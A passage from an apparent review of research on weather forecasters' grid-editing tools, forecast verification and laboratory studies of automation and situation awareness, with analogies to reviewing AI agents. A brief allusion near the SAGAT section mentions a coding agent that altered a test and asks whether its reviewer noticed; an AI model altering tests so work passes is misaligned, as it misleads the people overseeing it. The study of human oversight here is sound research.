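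The software did check some relationships, such as whether the rain on the weather map agreed with the stated chance of rain. Scott and Proton complained that nearly all such checks were mathematical rather than physical, so a "corrected" grid could give a less coherent picture of the atmosphere. The Mobile office's written advice included some of the physical questions that the program left out. Two forecasters using identical software could therefore get quite different amounts of help in thinking about causes.

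The old word processor didn't check anything, and a forecaster who typed "lows in the mid 50s" didn't have to give a dew point at all. Grids at least made the contradiction between temperature and dew point visible, and a curious forecaster could treat it as a clue.

### Three ways to enter a forecast

The preparation system offered three methods of entry, and forecasters could choose among them.

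Matrix entry was the oldest method, in which the forecaster typed values into a table for particular places and times. By 2003 the graphical method had largely replaced it, though matrix entry was still useful for fine adjustments.

Graphical entry was the editing described above. The forecaster worked on the picture until satisfied with it, and the numbers underneath became the forecast.

In model interpretation, by contrast, the forecaster adjusted the instructions by which software turned a model's output into a forecast, and never edited the finished grid. *Tools for Model Interpretation in the Interactive Forecast Preparation System*, by Boyer and Ruth, describes a process in which the forecaster first chose a model or set the proportions of a blend, then used sliders to change the thresholds between categories, such as the point at which a "slight" probability of rain became a "chance".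 Another tool let the forecaster adjust the forecast according to conditions in the model's atmosphere, for example by increasing snowfall wherever the model had air rising faster than a certain rate about three kilometres up, or by raising the chance of severe thunderstorms wherever the air was sufficiently unstable.

After every adjustment, the software reapplied all the instructions to the original model output, so, unlike in grid editing, the order of the adjustments could not change the result. The developers also planned rules linking elements, such as forecasting snow only where the temperature was below 32°F and the chance of precipitation was above 35%.

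To use model interpretation well, a forecaster needs an idea of what produces heavy snow and how the model represents it, which is close to a causal mental model of the guidance. But using the tool doesn't guarantee that understanding, because a forecaster could drag a slider back and forth until the map looked about right and learn very little.

Glahn and Ruth reported that most offices were not yet using model interpretation, and explained that it required more understanding and training than the other methods. They expected its use to spread as models improved. Their explanation is plausible, but forecasters had at least one other reason to prefer the editor. Boyer and Ruth admitted that threshold tools gave less control over details, and they had added a way to redraw contours partly for that reason. A forecaster on a deadline who wants one valley to be three degrees colder will naturally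 choose the tool that can make that change directly.

The service supplied both kinds of tool, and most offices chose the one that let them edit the output. This makes it harder to say whether a tool determines what its users learn.

The UK's Met Office had built a tool in which forecasters edited the causes of the weather. *GFE*, by Scott, Proton and colleagues, describes how forecasters altered a three-dimensional representation of the atmosphere. The software adjusted pressure and wind together to keep them physically consistent, then derived the forecast from the altered atmosphere. A forecaster who disagreed with the guidance therefore had to specify what the atmosphere would do differently. However, precipitation wasn't tied to the other altered fields, so forecasters had to cut, paste and move it by hand. Scott and colleagues were trying to build a similar tool in Anchorage, on top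 of the American editor, but had only a partly finished prototype at that stage.

### The designers' case

The new system offered the public and businesses more detailed and consistent forecasts. A typed paragraph covered several counties for half a day, while the grids could give the temperature in one small square at 3 p.m. on Thursday. Companies could combine the grids with other data, for instance to forecast the weather along a driver's route. Because every product came from one database, the marine forecast would no longer contradict the public one.

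Boyer and Ruth wrote that the new techniques would free forecasters from typing and let them focus on "the meteorology of a given weather situation". Glahn and Ruth likewise expected forecasters to use the time saved to apply science.

Forecasters helped develop the editor. From 1999, LeFebvre's team sent new versions to a group of field offices every six to eight weeks, starting with six offices and one national centre. The forecasters reported problems, proposed features and voted on what the programmers should do next. Over three years the team fixed more than 400 bugs and made more than 700 improvements.

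But LeFebvre also acknowledged that, when the project began, hardly anyone had tested whether forecasting by grid would work in a real office. Russell and Kreahling looked for a comprehensive analysis of the forecaster's task that could guide such tools and found none in the literature, as they report in *Understanding the Forecasting Process and Implications for Computing Tool Design*. Forecasters could easily report that a program crashed or needed too many clicks, but they would have had much more trouble noticing that they were gradually learning less from their work.

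The time savings were also slow to appear. At the office in Taunton, Massachusetts, many forecasters regularly worked past their eight-hour shifts. The managers lengthened the shifts to nine or ten hours and divided the forecast by time range, which Dellicarpini and Vallee say reduced each person's workload and left an hour or two for training or research on quiet days. In Mobile, Medlin warned newcomers that they would spend less time forecasting and more on "the mechanics required to generate forecast grids".

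Part of the trouble was that the service asked for much more once computers could produce it. Albany's coded city forecast had covered one station and five periods. During the transition it grew to 13 stations and 14 periods, or 182 combinations instead of five. Software filled in the values, but somebody still had to check them to make sure they were right.

### The critics' case

The best-known criticism came a generation before the grid editor, when forecasters in the service's Western Region still produced text. Leonard Snellman, the region's chief scientist, described in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (1977) forecasters who came to work, accepted the computer's guidance, put it into words and went home without once using their knowledge of meteorology. He called the habit "meteorological cancer" because it was spreading slowly.

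Snellman supported automation but objected to how managers wanted people to use it. Some proposed that forecasters should concentrate on the first few hours and leave the rest to the machine. Snellman asked whether forecasters who accepted the machine's guidance until a crisis could then be expected to perform well. He compared this to asking an athlete to play under pressure without ever practising. Bainbridge made a similar argument about plant operators six years later.

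Snellman also wanted different tools, including animated maps, local models, and quick access to similar weather from the past. He also proposed that forecasters be able to call up the values that had gone into a statistical forecast, so that they could judge these as well as the result. Many designers of AI review tools are still trying to give reviewers this kind of access to inputs.

When the grid editor arrived, critics thought it would make the old problem worse. Clifford Mass, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Washington, warned of "major conceptual and technical deficiencies" that endangered the service's ability to make skilful forecasts. Scott and colleagues, who quote Mass's warning, objected that once a forecaster had edited the surface values, those values no longer matched any consistent state of the atmosphere. Lance Bosart, a meteorologist at the University at Albany,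 argued in 2003 that forecasters who routinely relied on models instead of thinking for themselves would be in serious trouble when the weather was unusual.

In January 2004, up to 200 people met in Seattle to discuss the future of human forecasters. *The Future of Humans in an Increasingly Automated Forecast Process*, the article by Stuart, Market and colleagues that followed, reports as background in its introduction that forecasters at the Weather Service and elsewhere had complained that producing graphics and text could crowd out diagnosis and analysis. It doesn't give the number of forecasters who held this view.

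The article also distinguishes experience in the mechanics of producing a forecast from experience in working out what the atmosphere is doing, and recommends separate training in each throughout a forecaster's career. It suggests that forecasters might one day alter a model and study the results to investigate cause and effect. But one proposal in the article was that meteorologists should become "forecast managers" who, like airline pilots, step in only at critical times, which is the job that worried Bainbridge.

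Critics and designers could both be right, because a database of grids may serve the public far better than typed text and still be a poor way for forecasters to learn about the weather. Boyer and Ruth, who were on the designers' side, also doubted that people could add much by editing grids as they became more numerous and detailed. They proposed that forecasters adjust the interpretation of the models instead, but in practice forecasters edited less.

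### The turn to less editing

Australia's Bureau of Meteorology adopted the American editor and finished installing it in 2014. *Streamlining the graphical forecast process* (Just and Foley, 2020) compares the two countries' experiences. The Bureau had seen American offices develop their own tools and habits, which left visible seams in the national map. It therefore gave its own offices one common set of tools and only a few sources of guidance.

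Managers in New South Wales worried about the workload of editing seven days of grids. In 2012 local meteorologists wrote FirstCutForecast, a program that builds a full set of grids from a blend of several models. Forecasters there ran it for days 5 to 7 and changed the result only when the effect on the community strongly justified it. Other offices used it little at first. Early versions did not include thunderstorms, drizzle, fog or frost, and labelled all precipitation as showers or snow showers.

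The Bureau improved the program, which then produced forecasts broadly as good as the official ones. In 2018 and 2019 its forecasts became the standard starting point for days 3 to 7 across the country. Forecasters could still edit them where the program had known weaknesses and the weather mattered, but they had to record when they did so and why. The Bureau wanted these notes to improve its guidance and procedures. The notes may also have helped the forecasters by requiring them to have a reason for each edit.

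A blended forecast can be hard to explain physically. Suppose one model predicts a cold front at noon and 50°F at 3 p.m., while another delays the front until evening and predicts 66°F. An equal blend gives 58°F, which neither model predicts. That may well be the safest single number, since it can't be off by more than eight degrees if either model is right, but neither model's timing of the front would explain it. Just and Foley report that some forecasters disliked blends because they preferred a definite scenario that they could connect to a physical picture. Others feared that averaging would hide extreme events. Just and Foley reply that an extreme event will survive in the blend if the models agree on it.

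Some forecasters had a more personal objection. They felt that if they stopped altering the forecast, they would be giving up the work that had drawn them to the profession. Just and Foley answer that communities need forecasters more than ever to help them make decisions about dangerous weather. That may be true, but explaining a forecast to a flood manager uses different skills from making one.

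In the United States, the regions led the change. In 2008 the Central Region, which has 38 offices, set up a team of managers and union members. The team found that many offices weren't following the existing policy for days 4 to 7 and introduced a common process for those days. A later program, ForecastBuilder, could fill many of its grids from the National Blend of Models, a nationwide combination of model forecasts that the service corrects against an analysis of recent observations. In 2020 Just and Foley expected forecasters to keep intervening mainly in the first 24 to 36 hours, especially when significant weather threatened.

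Their account is now six years old and concentrates on one region, so we can't tell from it what American forecasters still edit in 2026. An online forum post reports that the service has removed all forecaster input for days 4 to 7. That would continue the trend, but the service would need to confirm it. The change would matter because forecasters who start from a blend can still edit it when they disagree, and they would lose that ability for those days.

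### Intervening without holding up the forecast

The Weather Company, a private forecaster based in Atlanta, went further in 2014. Under its old system, forecasters edited the guidance before publication, which delayed it by at least two hours. *A Human Over the Loop Forecast Paradigm at The Weather Company (TWC)*, by Rose, Eck and colleagues, describes a replacement that never holds the guidance back for editing. Forecasters draw a shape on a map and attach an instruction to it, such as an upper limit on temperature. When a customer requests a forecast, software takes the latest guidance, applies any instructions that cover that place and time, and delivers the result.

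In one of the company's training-style examples, an imaginary forecaster called Marco expects snow near Duluth, on Lake Superior, but thinks little will settle close to the water during the day. Marco draws a shape along the shore, chooses an instruction called "No Accumulation", restricts it to land below 800 feet and sets it to expire in the evening. The software then sets the ratio of snow depth to melted water very low, so hardly any snow builds up in the forecast. It doesn't change the temperature, the type of precipitation or the amount of water.

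Marco has a physical reason in mind, and the height limit expresses part of it. He doesn't record the rest, because the system needs only a place, a time and a limit. If the lake is keeping the shore too warm for snow to settle, the forecast temperature may need changing too, but the instruction doesn't change it.

The company surveyed its Atlanta forecasters in June 2015, after the system's first year. They liked its speed. One said that preparing the next 60 hours of forecasts for a third of the country had taken up to two hours and now took perhaps 30 minutes. Several had learned to trust the guidance with routine weather, and one found it hard to accept that their earlier edits hadn't improved the forecasts as much as they had thought.

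Forecasters complained most about how the forecast was displayed. The maps lagged behind the live forecast, often by half an hour or more, and there was no proper map of cloud or hourly temperature. Forecasters could click on a place to get its current forecast, so they looked for mistakes one point at a time, which one of them described as "flying blind". Another cited Snellman's phrase, "meteorological cancer", and worried that relying on the models for most of the forecast would make forecasters lazy about analysis.

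In Endsley's terms, these forecasters had lost some of their perception of the forecast. This particular display was at fault, and the company could have fixed it without going back to the two-hour delay. The worry about laziness is harder to address with a better map.

### What changed besides the screen

These documents describe what the tools allowed, how people used them and what they complained about. None reports a test of whether forecasters understood the weather or the models less well after the change. Even if understanding did decline, several other things could have caused it.

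Snellman saw forecasters copying guidance in the 1970s, when they were still writing text, so grid editing can't have started the problem. Models also kept improving, which gave forecasters less reason to question them whatever software they used. And the new software arrived with more products, new shift patterns and a great deal of training in how to operate it. A forecaster who stopped analysing the weather in 2003 may have done so because of the editor or because there were 182 city forecasts to check.

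Incentives also mattered. Snellman noted that forecasters were usually criticized for departing from guidance when they were wrong, but seldom praised for it when they were right. In December 1975, the Western Region began ranking its offices by how much their rain forecasts improved on the statistical guidance, and sent out the results every week. Snellman reports that forecasters immediately took more interest in the guidance and used their own skills more, and that the region's rain forecasts that winter were its best ever. This compares one winter with earlier ones, without a control group, but it suggests that managers could revive forecasters' efforts without changing their tools. Displays may have helped too, since Snellman credited part of the winning San Francisco office's success to its animated satellite pictures.

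The logs are ambiguous for another reason. Forecasters told Roberts that they typically worked out their forecast on a separate weather display and then used the editor to produce the grids, much as they had once used the text editor. A log of someone lowering the temperature 40 times might therefore come from mindless correction or from the last stage of an hour's careful analysis on another screen.

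Some offices had been using the editor for years before others had to, so researchers could have given forecasters in both groups the same unfamiliar weather situations and asked them to predict and explain the models' errors. Many of the early offices had volunteered and probably had keener staff, which could have skewed the comparison. Testing the same forecasters before and after their office switched would have avoided much of this problem.

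## Studies of how forecasters think and whether their edits help

A before-and-after test would have needed a way to learn how forecasters think. Psychologists had developed several by the time the grid editor arrived, mostly by interviewing forecasters and watching them work. A sociologist later spent nearly two years observing an office that had adopted the editor, and meteorologists scored the forecasts.

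### How experts differ from people who follow procedures

The psychologists Rebecca Pliske, Beth Crandall and Gary Klein interviewed weather forecasters, many of them in the military. They belonged to a tradition that studies how people make decisions outside the laboratory. One of its main techniques is the critical decision method, in which an interviewer takes a person back through a real case and asks about the decisions in it. In a dissertation that reviews this research, Argyle (2016) notes that such interviews produce rich detail but that their conclusions are hard to test or apply elsewhere.

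Pliske and colleagues sorted forecasters by how they thought. *Proficiency Scaling of Warning Forecasters* (LaDue, Heinselman and Hoffman, 2013) describes the three types that best fit the National Weather Service. "Scientists" adapt their strategy to the day's problem, keep questioning their own reasoning and ask "what if?" to anticipate trouble. "Proceduralists" apply a fixed set of strategies and don't question them. "Mechanics" always follow the standard procedure, know little about the ideas behind it and want only to get the job done. A mechanic with a grid editor would presumably do little but output editing, while a scientist might use it quite differently.

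Pliske and colleagues also counted how often several kinds of thinking appeared in forecasters' accounts of their forecasts. LaDue and colleagues reproduce the frequencies:

| Kind of thinking | High skill | Medium skill | Low skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing patterns | 3.8 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Seeking information | 3.8 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Making meaning | 5.0 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Picturing the weather | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
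| Reflecting on one's own thinking | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

"Making meaning" is organising and explaining weather information to make sense of it. The most skilled forecasters did this more than three times as often as the least skilled. But the least skilled sought information slightly more often than the middle group, so a tool that only offers more charts may not give them what they lack.

These counts depend on what people say, which training can change. In an experiment by LaDue and colleagues, 12 forecasters each worked through four past storms, then watched a recording of their own screen and explained their decisions. Even the less experienced ones explained what the radar patterns meant, because their introductory course had taught them to. Similarly, a reviewer who has learned to write a rationale for every decision might look thoughtful because of that training.

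The best forecasters in Pliske's research visualized the atmosphere in motion and used their sources flexibly. LaDue and Cohen (2018), in *Facilitating the Self-Directed Learning Efforts of Professional Meteorologists*, report that only two of the military forecasters had reached this level, both after long experience. If that was typical, grid editing can't have deprived most forecasters of a deep understanding of the weather, because they never had it. Civilian forecasters may have been better, though, since LaDue and colleagues describe their radar training as more intensive.

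Jones and Joslyn found something similar in the US Navy. For *The MURI Uncertainty Monitor (MUM)*, they recorded four forecasters on Whidbey Island, near Seattle, thinking aloud while writing airport forecasts. Few showed any sign of building a complex mental model of the atmosphere. Most applied rules of thumb, such as forecasting strong southerly winds whenever a weather system approached the coast. All assessed how far to trust the computer models, but they rarely checked the models' recent performance.

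In a follow-up survey, forecasters rated the models and listed how they had evaluated them for each forecast. They mostly kept to the same sources and checks even when they thought the models were performing poorly, contrary to what Jones and Joslyn had expected. The researchers suspected that deadlines and constant interruptions left forecasters too little working memory for more demanding methods. Like the forecasters Snellman criticised, these forecasters were writing text, not editing grids.

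Thinking aloud may also miss some of an expert's reasoning. Russell and Kreahling, who observed two Weather Service offices, found that experienced forecasters could recognise a weather pattern from a few data points and infer the rest, while a beginner might have to examine many layers of the atmosphere. An expert could therefore have built a mental model too quickly to describe it. Trafton's *Turning pictures into numbers* (2000) found that expert forecasters using complex displays formed a qualitative mental model first and then derived numbers from it. With the grid editor, the numbers come first unless the forecaster has already studied the weather using other sources.

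The fullest account of this research is *Minding the Weather*, a book by Robert Hoffman, Daphne LaDue and three colleagues, first published in 2017. It draws on interviews and on concept maps, which are diagrams of how an expert connects ideas. According to Patrick McCarthy's review, the book shows that relying on models and rules of thumb stunts forecasters' professional growth. Experts, by contrast, remember many past successes and failures and like to tell stories about them.

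The book describes Project Phoenix, an experiment at Canada's weather service, which found that forecasters had become so dependent on models that their performance suffered. The service introduced new training, and performance improved. This suggests that an employer can change how forecasters use guidance without giving them a different screen. However, McCarthy co-founded the project, so the review isn't an independent assessment of its success.

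### What the researchers wanted from tools

Jones and Joslyn wanted a display that would make the comparisons forecasters avoided. Their prototype showed the models' recent performance on the left, the uncertainty of the coming forecast on the right, and the models' starting conditions over a satellite picture in the middle. The uncertainty panel used traffic lights to compare the current spread among several model runs with past spreads. A light was red if the spread was in the top twelfth of past values, yellow if it was in the next twelfth, and green otherwise.

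A light was therefore green about 83% of the time by design, so a busy forecaster could concentrate on the lights that weren't. The lights showed where the models disagreed but not why. A second display was better suited to finding causes. It plotted the range of the model runs for the past two days against what had happened, so a forecaster could see whether the models kept erring in the same direction.

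Russell and Kreahling were more concerned with feedback. A Weather Service forecast covered 16 to 20 weather elements over seven days and came out at least four times a day, so there were at least 448 values a day (16 × 7 × 4) to check for a single place. Forecasters remembered a badly wrong forecast for years, but could fail to notice that they were forecasting one town two degrees too warm. They also tended to dismiss signs that the weather was changing when this would mean redoing their own forecast. Russell and Kreahling thought that designers should show forecasters their errors in a way that improved their work without demoralising them. Forecasters feared that managers would use the scores to punish them.

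LaDue and Cohen suggest an easier method, which is for forecasters to keep a journal of their reasons and reread it afterwards. They cite a 2006 exercise by the meteorologist Patrick Market, whose students wrote a discussion of their forecasts every other week. Some aspects of their forecasts were significantly better in the weeks when they wrote one. The same students made forecasts in both kinds of week, so differences in talent can't explain the improvement. It is less certain that professionals would benefit as much, because they might soon write the discussion out of habit.

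New forecasters best learned how to think about a problem by hearing an experienced colleague explain it. LaDue and Cohen report that veterans started these conversations when they felt like it, and that novices learned much faster in offices where the conversations were common.

### An office five years after the change

Phaedra Daipha's *Producing the Weather Forecast* (2015), an excerpt from the book *Masters of Uncertainty*, describes shifts at a Weather Service office that Daipha calls Neborough. By 2008 the office had been using the new preparation system for five years.

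Every shift began with a briefing at the outgoing forecaster's desk. The two forecasters looked at the weather displays together while the outgoing one controlled the mouse and explained which model they had preferred and why. Briefings lasted from a few seconds to more than ten minutes, and some became long discussions of the models' biases or similar past weather.

In one briefing, Dick, who had worked the midnight shift, told Margaret that he still expected storms that day because cold air was arriving high in the atmosphere. He said the forecast could go wrong if storms already active to the southwest moved in and stabilised the air, or if the cold air took too long to arrive. Margaret said it felt comfortable outside, so the instability must all be higher up.

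Margaret took over Dick's forecast along with its cause and two warning signs. If the cold air came late, she would know which part of his reasoning had failed and could work out what else to change. The grids would have given her only the forecast values. Her understanding was close to a causal mental model of the atmosphere. Forecasters also needed a causal mental model of the guidance, which they passed on when they discussed the forecast models' biases.

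Daipha calls this kind of work "screenwork", and observed that forecasters found it hard even to talk about the weather without a display in front of them. Each forecaster had saved templates, called Procedures, that brought up complicated combinations of charts in seconds. Most forecasters said they used these only for convenience, but Daipha concluded that time pressure and the amount of information had produced "a near absolute dependency" on them.

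One afternoon, a forecaster named Phil was called away from office work because severe storms were possible. He loaded six sources from one of his own templates, chose five of about 25 from another, and borrowed a colleague's radar template because he liked how clean it looked. Within fifteen minutes, he and another forecaster were ready to issue a severe thunderstorm watch.

A template like this can record a forecaster's expertise. Phil and another forecaster had organised many of theirs by type of weather, as they had learned to do at the same university, so the menu reflected a theory of which charts matter in which situation. But forecasters who borrow a template don't necessarily learn why each chart is in it. This gap in their understanding might not show until the weather fits none of the templates, and Daipha doesn't describe a test of that.

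Forecasters at Neborough were still arguing about causes in their briefings five years after the change to grid editing, which suggests that it had not completely displaced understanding. But they did much of this on the weather displays rather than in the editor, so we can't attribute much of it to the editor. Producing grids may still have taken time away from analysis, which would fit Daipha's description of forecasters struggling to keep up. But budget cuts had also reduced the staff, and the office had taken on more duties, many of which came with the new system. Daipha studied one office after the change, so the research can't show how its briefings compared with those of 1998.

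Some evidence also suggests that forecasters can think alike with different tools. Argyle cites a 2004 comparison by Kirschenbaum, who observed very similar decision making among American and Australian forecasters despite their using different technology and decision aids. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the grid editor, and people can follow similar steps with different degrees of understanding.

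### Whether the edits improved the forecasts

Forecast verification usually reduces a season's forecasts to an average. For temperature, the usual score is the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the miss. For the chance of rain it is often the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if it rained and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. Suppose the guidance gives a 40% chance of rain and a forecaster raises it to 70%. The edit lowers the score from 0.36 to 0.09 if it rains, but raises it from 0.16 to 0.49 if it stays dry. Edits like this improve the average score only if it rains on more than 55% of such occasions.

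In comparisons from before the grid editor, forecasters generally did better than statistical guidance on rain and on maximum and minimum temperature 12 to 24 hours ahead, but only about as well at 36 to 48 hours. The guidance predicted cloud amount better at every lead time. The guidance was also improving at least as fast as the forecasters, who could consult it before making their own forecasts.

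In 2005 Jeffrey Baars and Clifford Mass, the atmospheric scientist who had criticised the grid editor, compared a year of Weather Service forecasts with Model Output Statistics at 29 American stations. A simple average of the statistical forecasts from several models did as well as the human forecasters or better, for temperature and the chance of rain. The humans did best relative to the statistical forecasts on the first day and when temperatures were far from normal. Just and Foley report that the Central Region's team cited the study when recommending an investigation into a blend of models for days 4 to 7.

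Later assessments are similar but less specific. Novak (2017), in *Trends in the Evolving Role of the Forecaster*, called the record of human-edited forecasts "decidedly mixed", varying with the weather element, the lead time and how unusual the weather was. Stuart, Hartfield and colleagues (2022), in *The Evolving Role of Humans in Weather Prediction and Communication*, listed Baars and Mass among the evidence that automated forecasts may be more accurate than human ones, and asked whether editing automated forecasts was really forecasting. They expected that forecasters would come to edit the grids only for high-impact events.

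The Australian Bureau of Meteorology used its automated first draft, FirstCutForecast, as a benchmark to see where forecasters were adding value. Overall, the draft was about as good as the official forecast, which suggests that many edits had little effect or cancelled one another out. Just and Foley don't break this result down by weather element or lead time, so some edits could have been well worth making.

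The drafts also often changed less from one issue to the next, which the Bureau measured with a "flip-flop index". If successive forecasts for Saturday are 70°F, 62°F and 71°F, people will have trouble planning around them even if the last one is right. But stable forecasts aren't necessarily accurate, since a forecaster who predicted 65°F every day of the year would never flip-flop.

Forecasters sometimes dispute the data used to judge their edits. The Weather Service checks forecasts against an analysis that combines observations with a model, and it uses the same analysis to correct its national blend. Some forecasters complained that the analysis gave less extreme values than airport weather stations recorded. If an airport thermometer read 95°F and the analysis gave 92°F, a forecaster who raised the guidance from 92°F to 95°F would be exactly right according to the thermometer but three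 degrees too high according to the analysis. Australian forecasters had similar doubts about their analysis, so the Bureau scored the grids against station observations instead.

### Rare and dangerous weather

Average error can hide the value of the edits that matter most. Suppose a forecaster edits 50 of 100 temperature forecasts. On 40 ordinary days the edits make the forecast one degree worse, and on ten days of extreme heat they make it four degrees better. The total change in error is 40 × 1 − 10 × 4 = 0, so the average error is the same as it would be without the edits, even though the edits on hot days would help a hospital prepare for a heatwave. The forecaster could do better still by leaving the forecasts for ordinary days unchanged, which is roughly the approach set out in the current Australian procedures.

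This is the strongest reason for scoring dangerous weather separately, but it doesn't prove that forecasters are good at forecasting it. Baars and Mass's finding about unusual temperatures supports the forecasters. Just and Foley's defence of blends covers only extreme events on which the models agree, so it doesn't address cases where a single model correctly predicts one.

Rare events are also hard to score because there are so few of them. LaDue and colleagues report that the national average lead time for Weather Service tornado warnings was 18 minutes, or 14 if tornadoes that struck before the warning are counted as zero. In their simulation, 92% of forecasters' lead times for one weak tornado exceeded 18 minutes, but only 58% did for the first tornado in another case.

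The forecasters were using a new kind of radar that might show more clearly how storms develop. In an earlier trial, three teams with data from this radar outperformed three teams without it. The better display may have improved their decisions, but LaDue and colleagues point out that some teams clearly had more experience with that type of storm. With only six teams, it is hard to separate the effect of the display from the effect of experience.

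### AI weather models

AI weather models make forecasts using patterns learned from past weather records, instead of calculating how the atmosphere will develop from the equations of physics. This makes their predictions harder to explain.

Norwegian forecasters have described what they would need to trust such models. *Forecaster perspectives on model quality and verification at the Norwegian Meteorological Institute* (Remes, Køltzow and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops held with 50 forecasters in three cities between April 2024 and June 2025. The researchers left AI models out of the first workshop because none was yet close to routine use at the institute, but asked about them in the two later cities. Forecasters wanted proof that the AI models did at least as well as the old ones, with case studies of extreme weather. They wanted to run both kinds side by side for at least 6 to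 12 months to learn the AI models' strengths and weaknesses in real situations. They also wanted to know what data the models had learned from and whether the results were physically consistent.

Most of these requests are for information that would help forecasters build a causal mental model. Forecasters could learn from summary scores how often a model was wrong, but they wanted to know in which situations. One wished for a way to look up similar weather in the past and see how the models had forecast it. In 1977, Leonard Snellman had also asked for quick access to similar past weather.

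Forecasters in the workshops also rated the existing models. They wrote a weather element or a model on a sticky note and placed it on a board to show how good they thought the forecasts were and how sure they were. They were confident in their judgement on 81% of the notes and rated the models poorly on 60%. They thought the models forecast widespread rain well but fog, cloud and showers badly. They also said the models forecast temperatures that were too high on the coldest winter nights.

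Remes and colleagues found that several of these opinions matched weaknesses documented in earlier reports. That is encouraging, because knowing where a model fails is part of understanding it. But each workshop began with a presentation of the latest season's verification results, so some forecasters may have been repeating what they had just heard. The forecasters also said they learned about the models mainly on their own shifts, by repeatedly comparing forecasts with what happened. A forecaster who stops comparing them because the AI model is usually right would lose this way of learning.

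### Why a score can't show understanding

A forecaster might lower tonight's temperature forecast from 62°F to 56°F because they expect the sky to clear. If the sky stays cloudy but a cold front arrives early and brings the temperature down to 56°F, the forecast has zero error even though the reasoning behind it was wrong. Another forecaster might correctly judge that the front will probably arrive early, forecast 56°F, and miss by six degrees because this time the front doesn't arrive early.

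Luck of this kind should mostly even out over many forecasts. But even then, the official score, like the accuracy of the reviewed refunds, depends on the machine as well as the person. Subtracting the guidance's score measures the effect of the edits, but a forecaster who examines the guidance, understands why it is right and leaves it alone would unfairly get a zero, the same as someone who never looked at it.

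The scoring method can also mislead. Remes and colleagues describe the "double penalty", which occurs when a detailed model predicts a storm close to where it occurs but not exactly there. The score counts one error where the storm occurred but wasn't predicted, and another where it was predicted but didn't occur. A model that predicted no storm would get only the first error, although its forecast would be less informative to the forecaster.

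Argyle cites research with a similar warning, that nobody can assess situation awareness from performance alone. Asking forecasters to predict and explain the guidance's errors would be a better test, and the Australian notes on why forecasters intervened are a place to start. If a forecaster writes that the draft misses fog when the wind is light, the Bureau could check that against other nights with light winds.

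## Laboratory experiments on operators of automated systems

In these experiments, students, pilots or plant operators run simulated systems while researchers vary how much the automation does or how much information it displays about itself. Unlike real weather, which a forecaster has to follow as it happens, a simulation can be paused so that researchers can ask operators what is happening and what will happen next. Researchers can also make the automation fail whenever they choose.

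### Stopping the simulation to ask questions

In Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers freeze a simulation to question the operator, then score the answers against the simulator's record of that moment.

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, used SAGAT with 24 US Army aviators, who handled four cockpit-like tasks at once while software took some of them over. They give an example of a question for each level of awareness:

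- Perception: "What is your current system monitoring light configuration?"
- Comprehension: "Which tasks were automated at any point over the previous round?"
- Projection: "How many seconds until the next subjective workload prompt?"

The workload prompt was a request, every 30 seconds, to rate how hard the work felt. These questions are easy to score but don't test understanding deeply. A participant could list the automated tasks from memory and predict the prompt by sensing when 30 seconds had passed. *Bridging the gap*, a Seaways article about ship simulators, has more demanding examples. A trainee might have to explain what the surrounding traffic means for the ship's planned route, or predict the hazards of the next 10 to 15 minutes. Two experiments that both report a comprehension score can therefore have measured quite different things.

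For the refund shop's coding agent, an experimenter could freeze the screen after step 5 and ask the reviewer how many tests had failed, what the altered test was for, and whether the program would now handle an order that arrived in two parcels. These questions are all about the current run. Asking what the agent would do with a failing test in some other program would come closer to testing the reviewer's causal mental model.

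A simpler method is to ask people how aware they felt. In the Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators rate the demands on their attention, how much attention they had available, and how well they understood the situation after a session ends. But people can't report what they failed to notice, and they may feel that they understood a session because it went well.

The two methods can give different results. In the Army experiment, SAGAT scores varied with the display and with the way the software took over tasks, but SART ratings hardly changed. In a review of 17 experiments, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) describe another case in which extra information about an automated agent improved SAGAT scores but not SART ratings. They suggest that SART may measure people's confidence in their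 awareness more than the awareness itself. The software practitioners who claimed full understanding of their agents while doubting what those agents reported may also have been expressing confidence more than actual understanding.

SAGAT interrupts the work, so it is hard to use outside a simulator. Because it relies on memory, it may also underrate an operator who sensibly doesn't memorise a number that is always on screen. This would matter for reviewers of AI agents, who can usually scroll back through the trace.

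### How much the automation does

The classic experiment on losing track of an automated process is by Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants made decisions in a car navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules to reach a recommendation. Endsley and Kiris compared five ways of dividing the work:

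1. The participant decided alone.
2. The system made a recommendation and the participant decided.
3. The system chose, but acted only if the participant agreed.
4. The system acted unless the participant vetoed its choice.
5. The system decided and acted without the participant.

The third arrangement is much like a permission prompt. Then the expert system failed, and participants had to make the decisions themselves.

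After the failure, people who had been working under full automation took longer to decide than people who had been deciding for themselves all along. Intermediate levels of automation impaired people less than full automation did. Participants with low situation awareness were also slower to decide, as the theory predicts.

Participants under full automation knew the basic facts about as well as the others did, but they had a poorer grasp of what those facts meant. If they had stopped watching the screen, they should have missed the facts as well. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, meaning that people who are given a decision think less about the information behind it than people who have to make one.

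This supports the prediction that reviewers who make some of the decisions will cope better with failures. But recovery was measured by how long participants took, and many reviewers of AI output have time to spare, so a slow but correct diagnosis would do little harm.

Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), because a single experiment could be a fluke. They divided automated work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. In a hospital, for instance, software might flag a symptom, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment and run the pump that delivers the drug. The researchers counted a system as more automated if it reached a later stage or did more of the work within a stage.

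Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so Onnasch and colleagues worked with rankings. For each experiment they calculated Kendall's tau (τ), which measures how far two rankings agree. When there are no ties, the formula is:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Suppose systems A, B, C and D are in order of increasing automation, and operators recover from a failure best with A, then B, then D, then C. Operators recover better with the more automated system in only one of the six pairs, C and D, so τ = (1 − 5) ÷ 6 = −0.67. A value of −1 would mean that every increase in automation made recovery worse, whether by a little or a lot.

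| Measure | Experiments | Average τ with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
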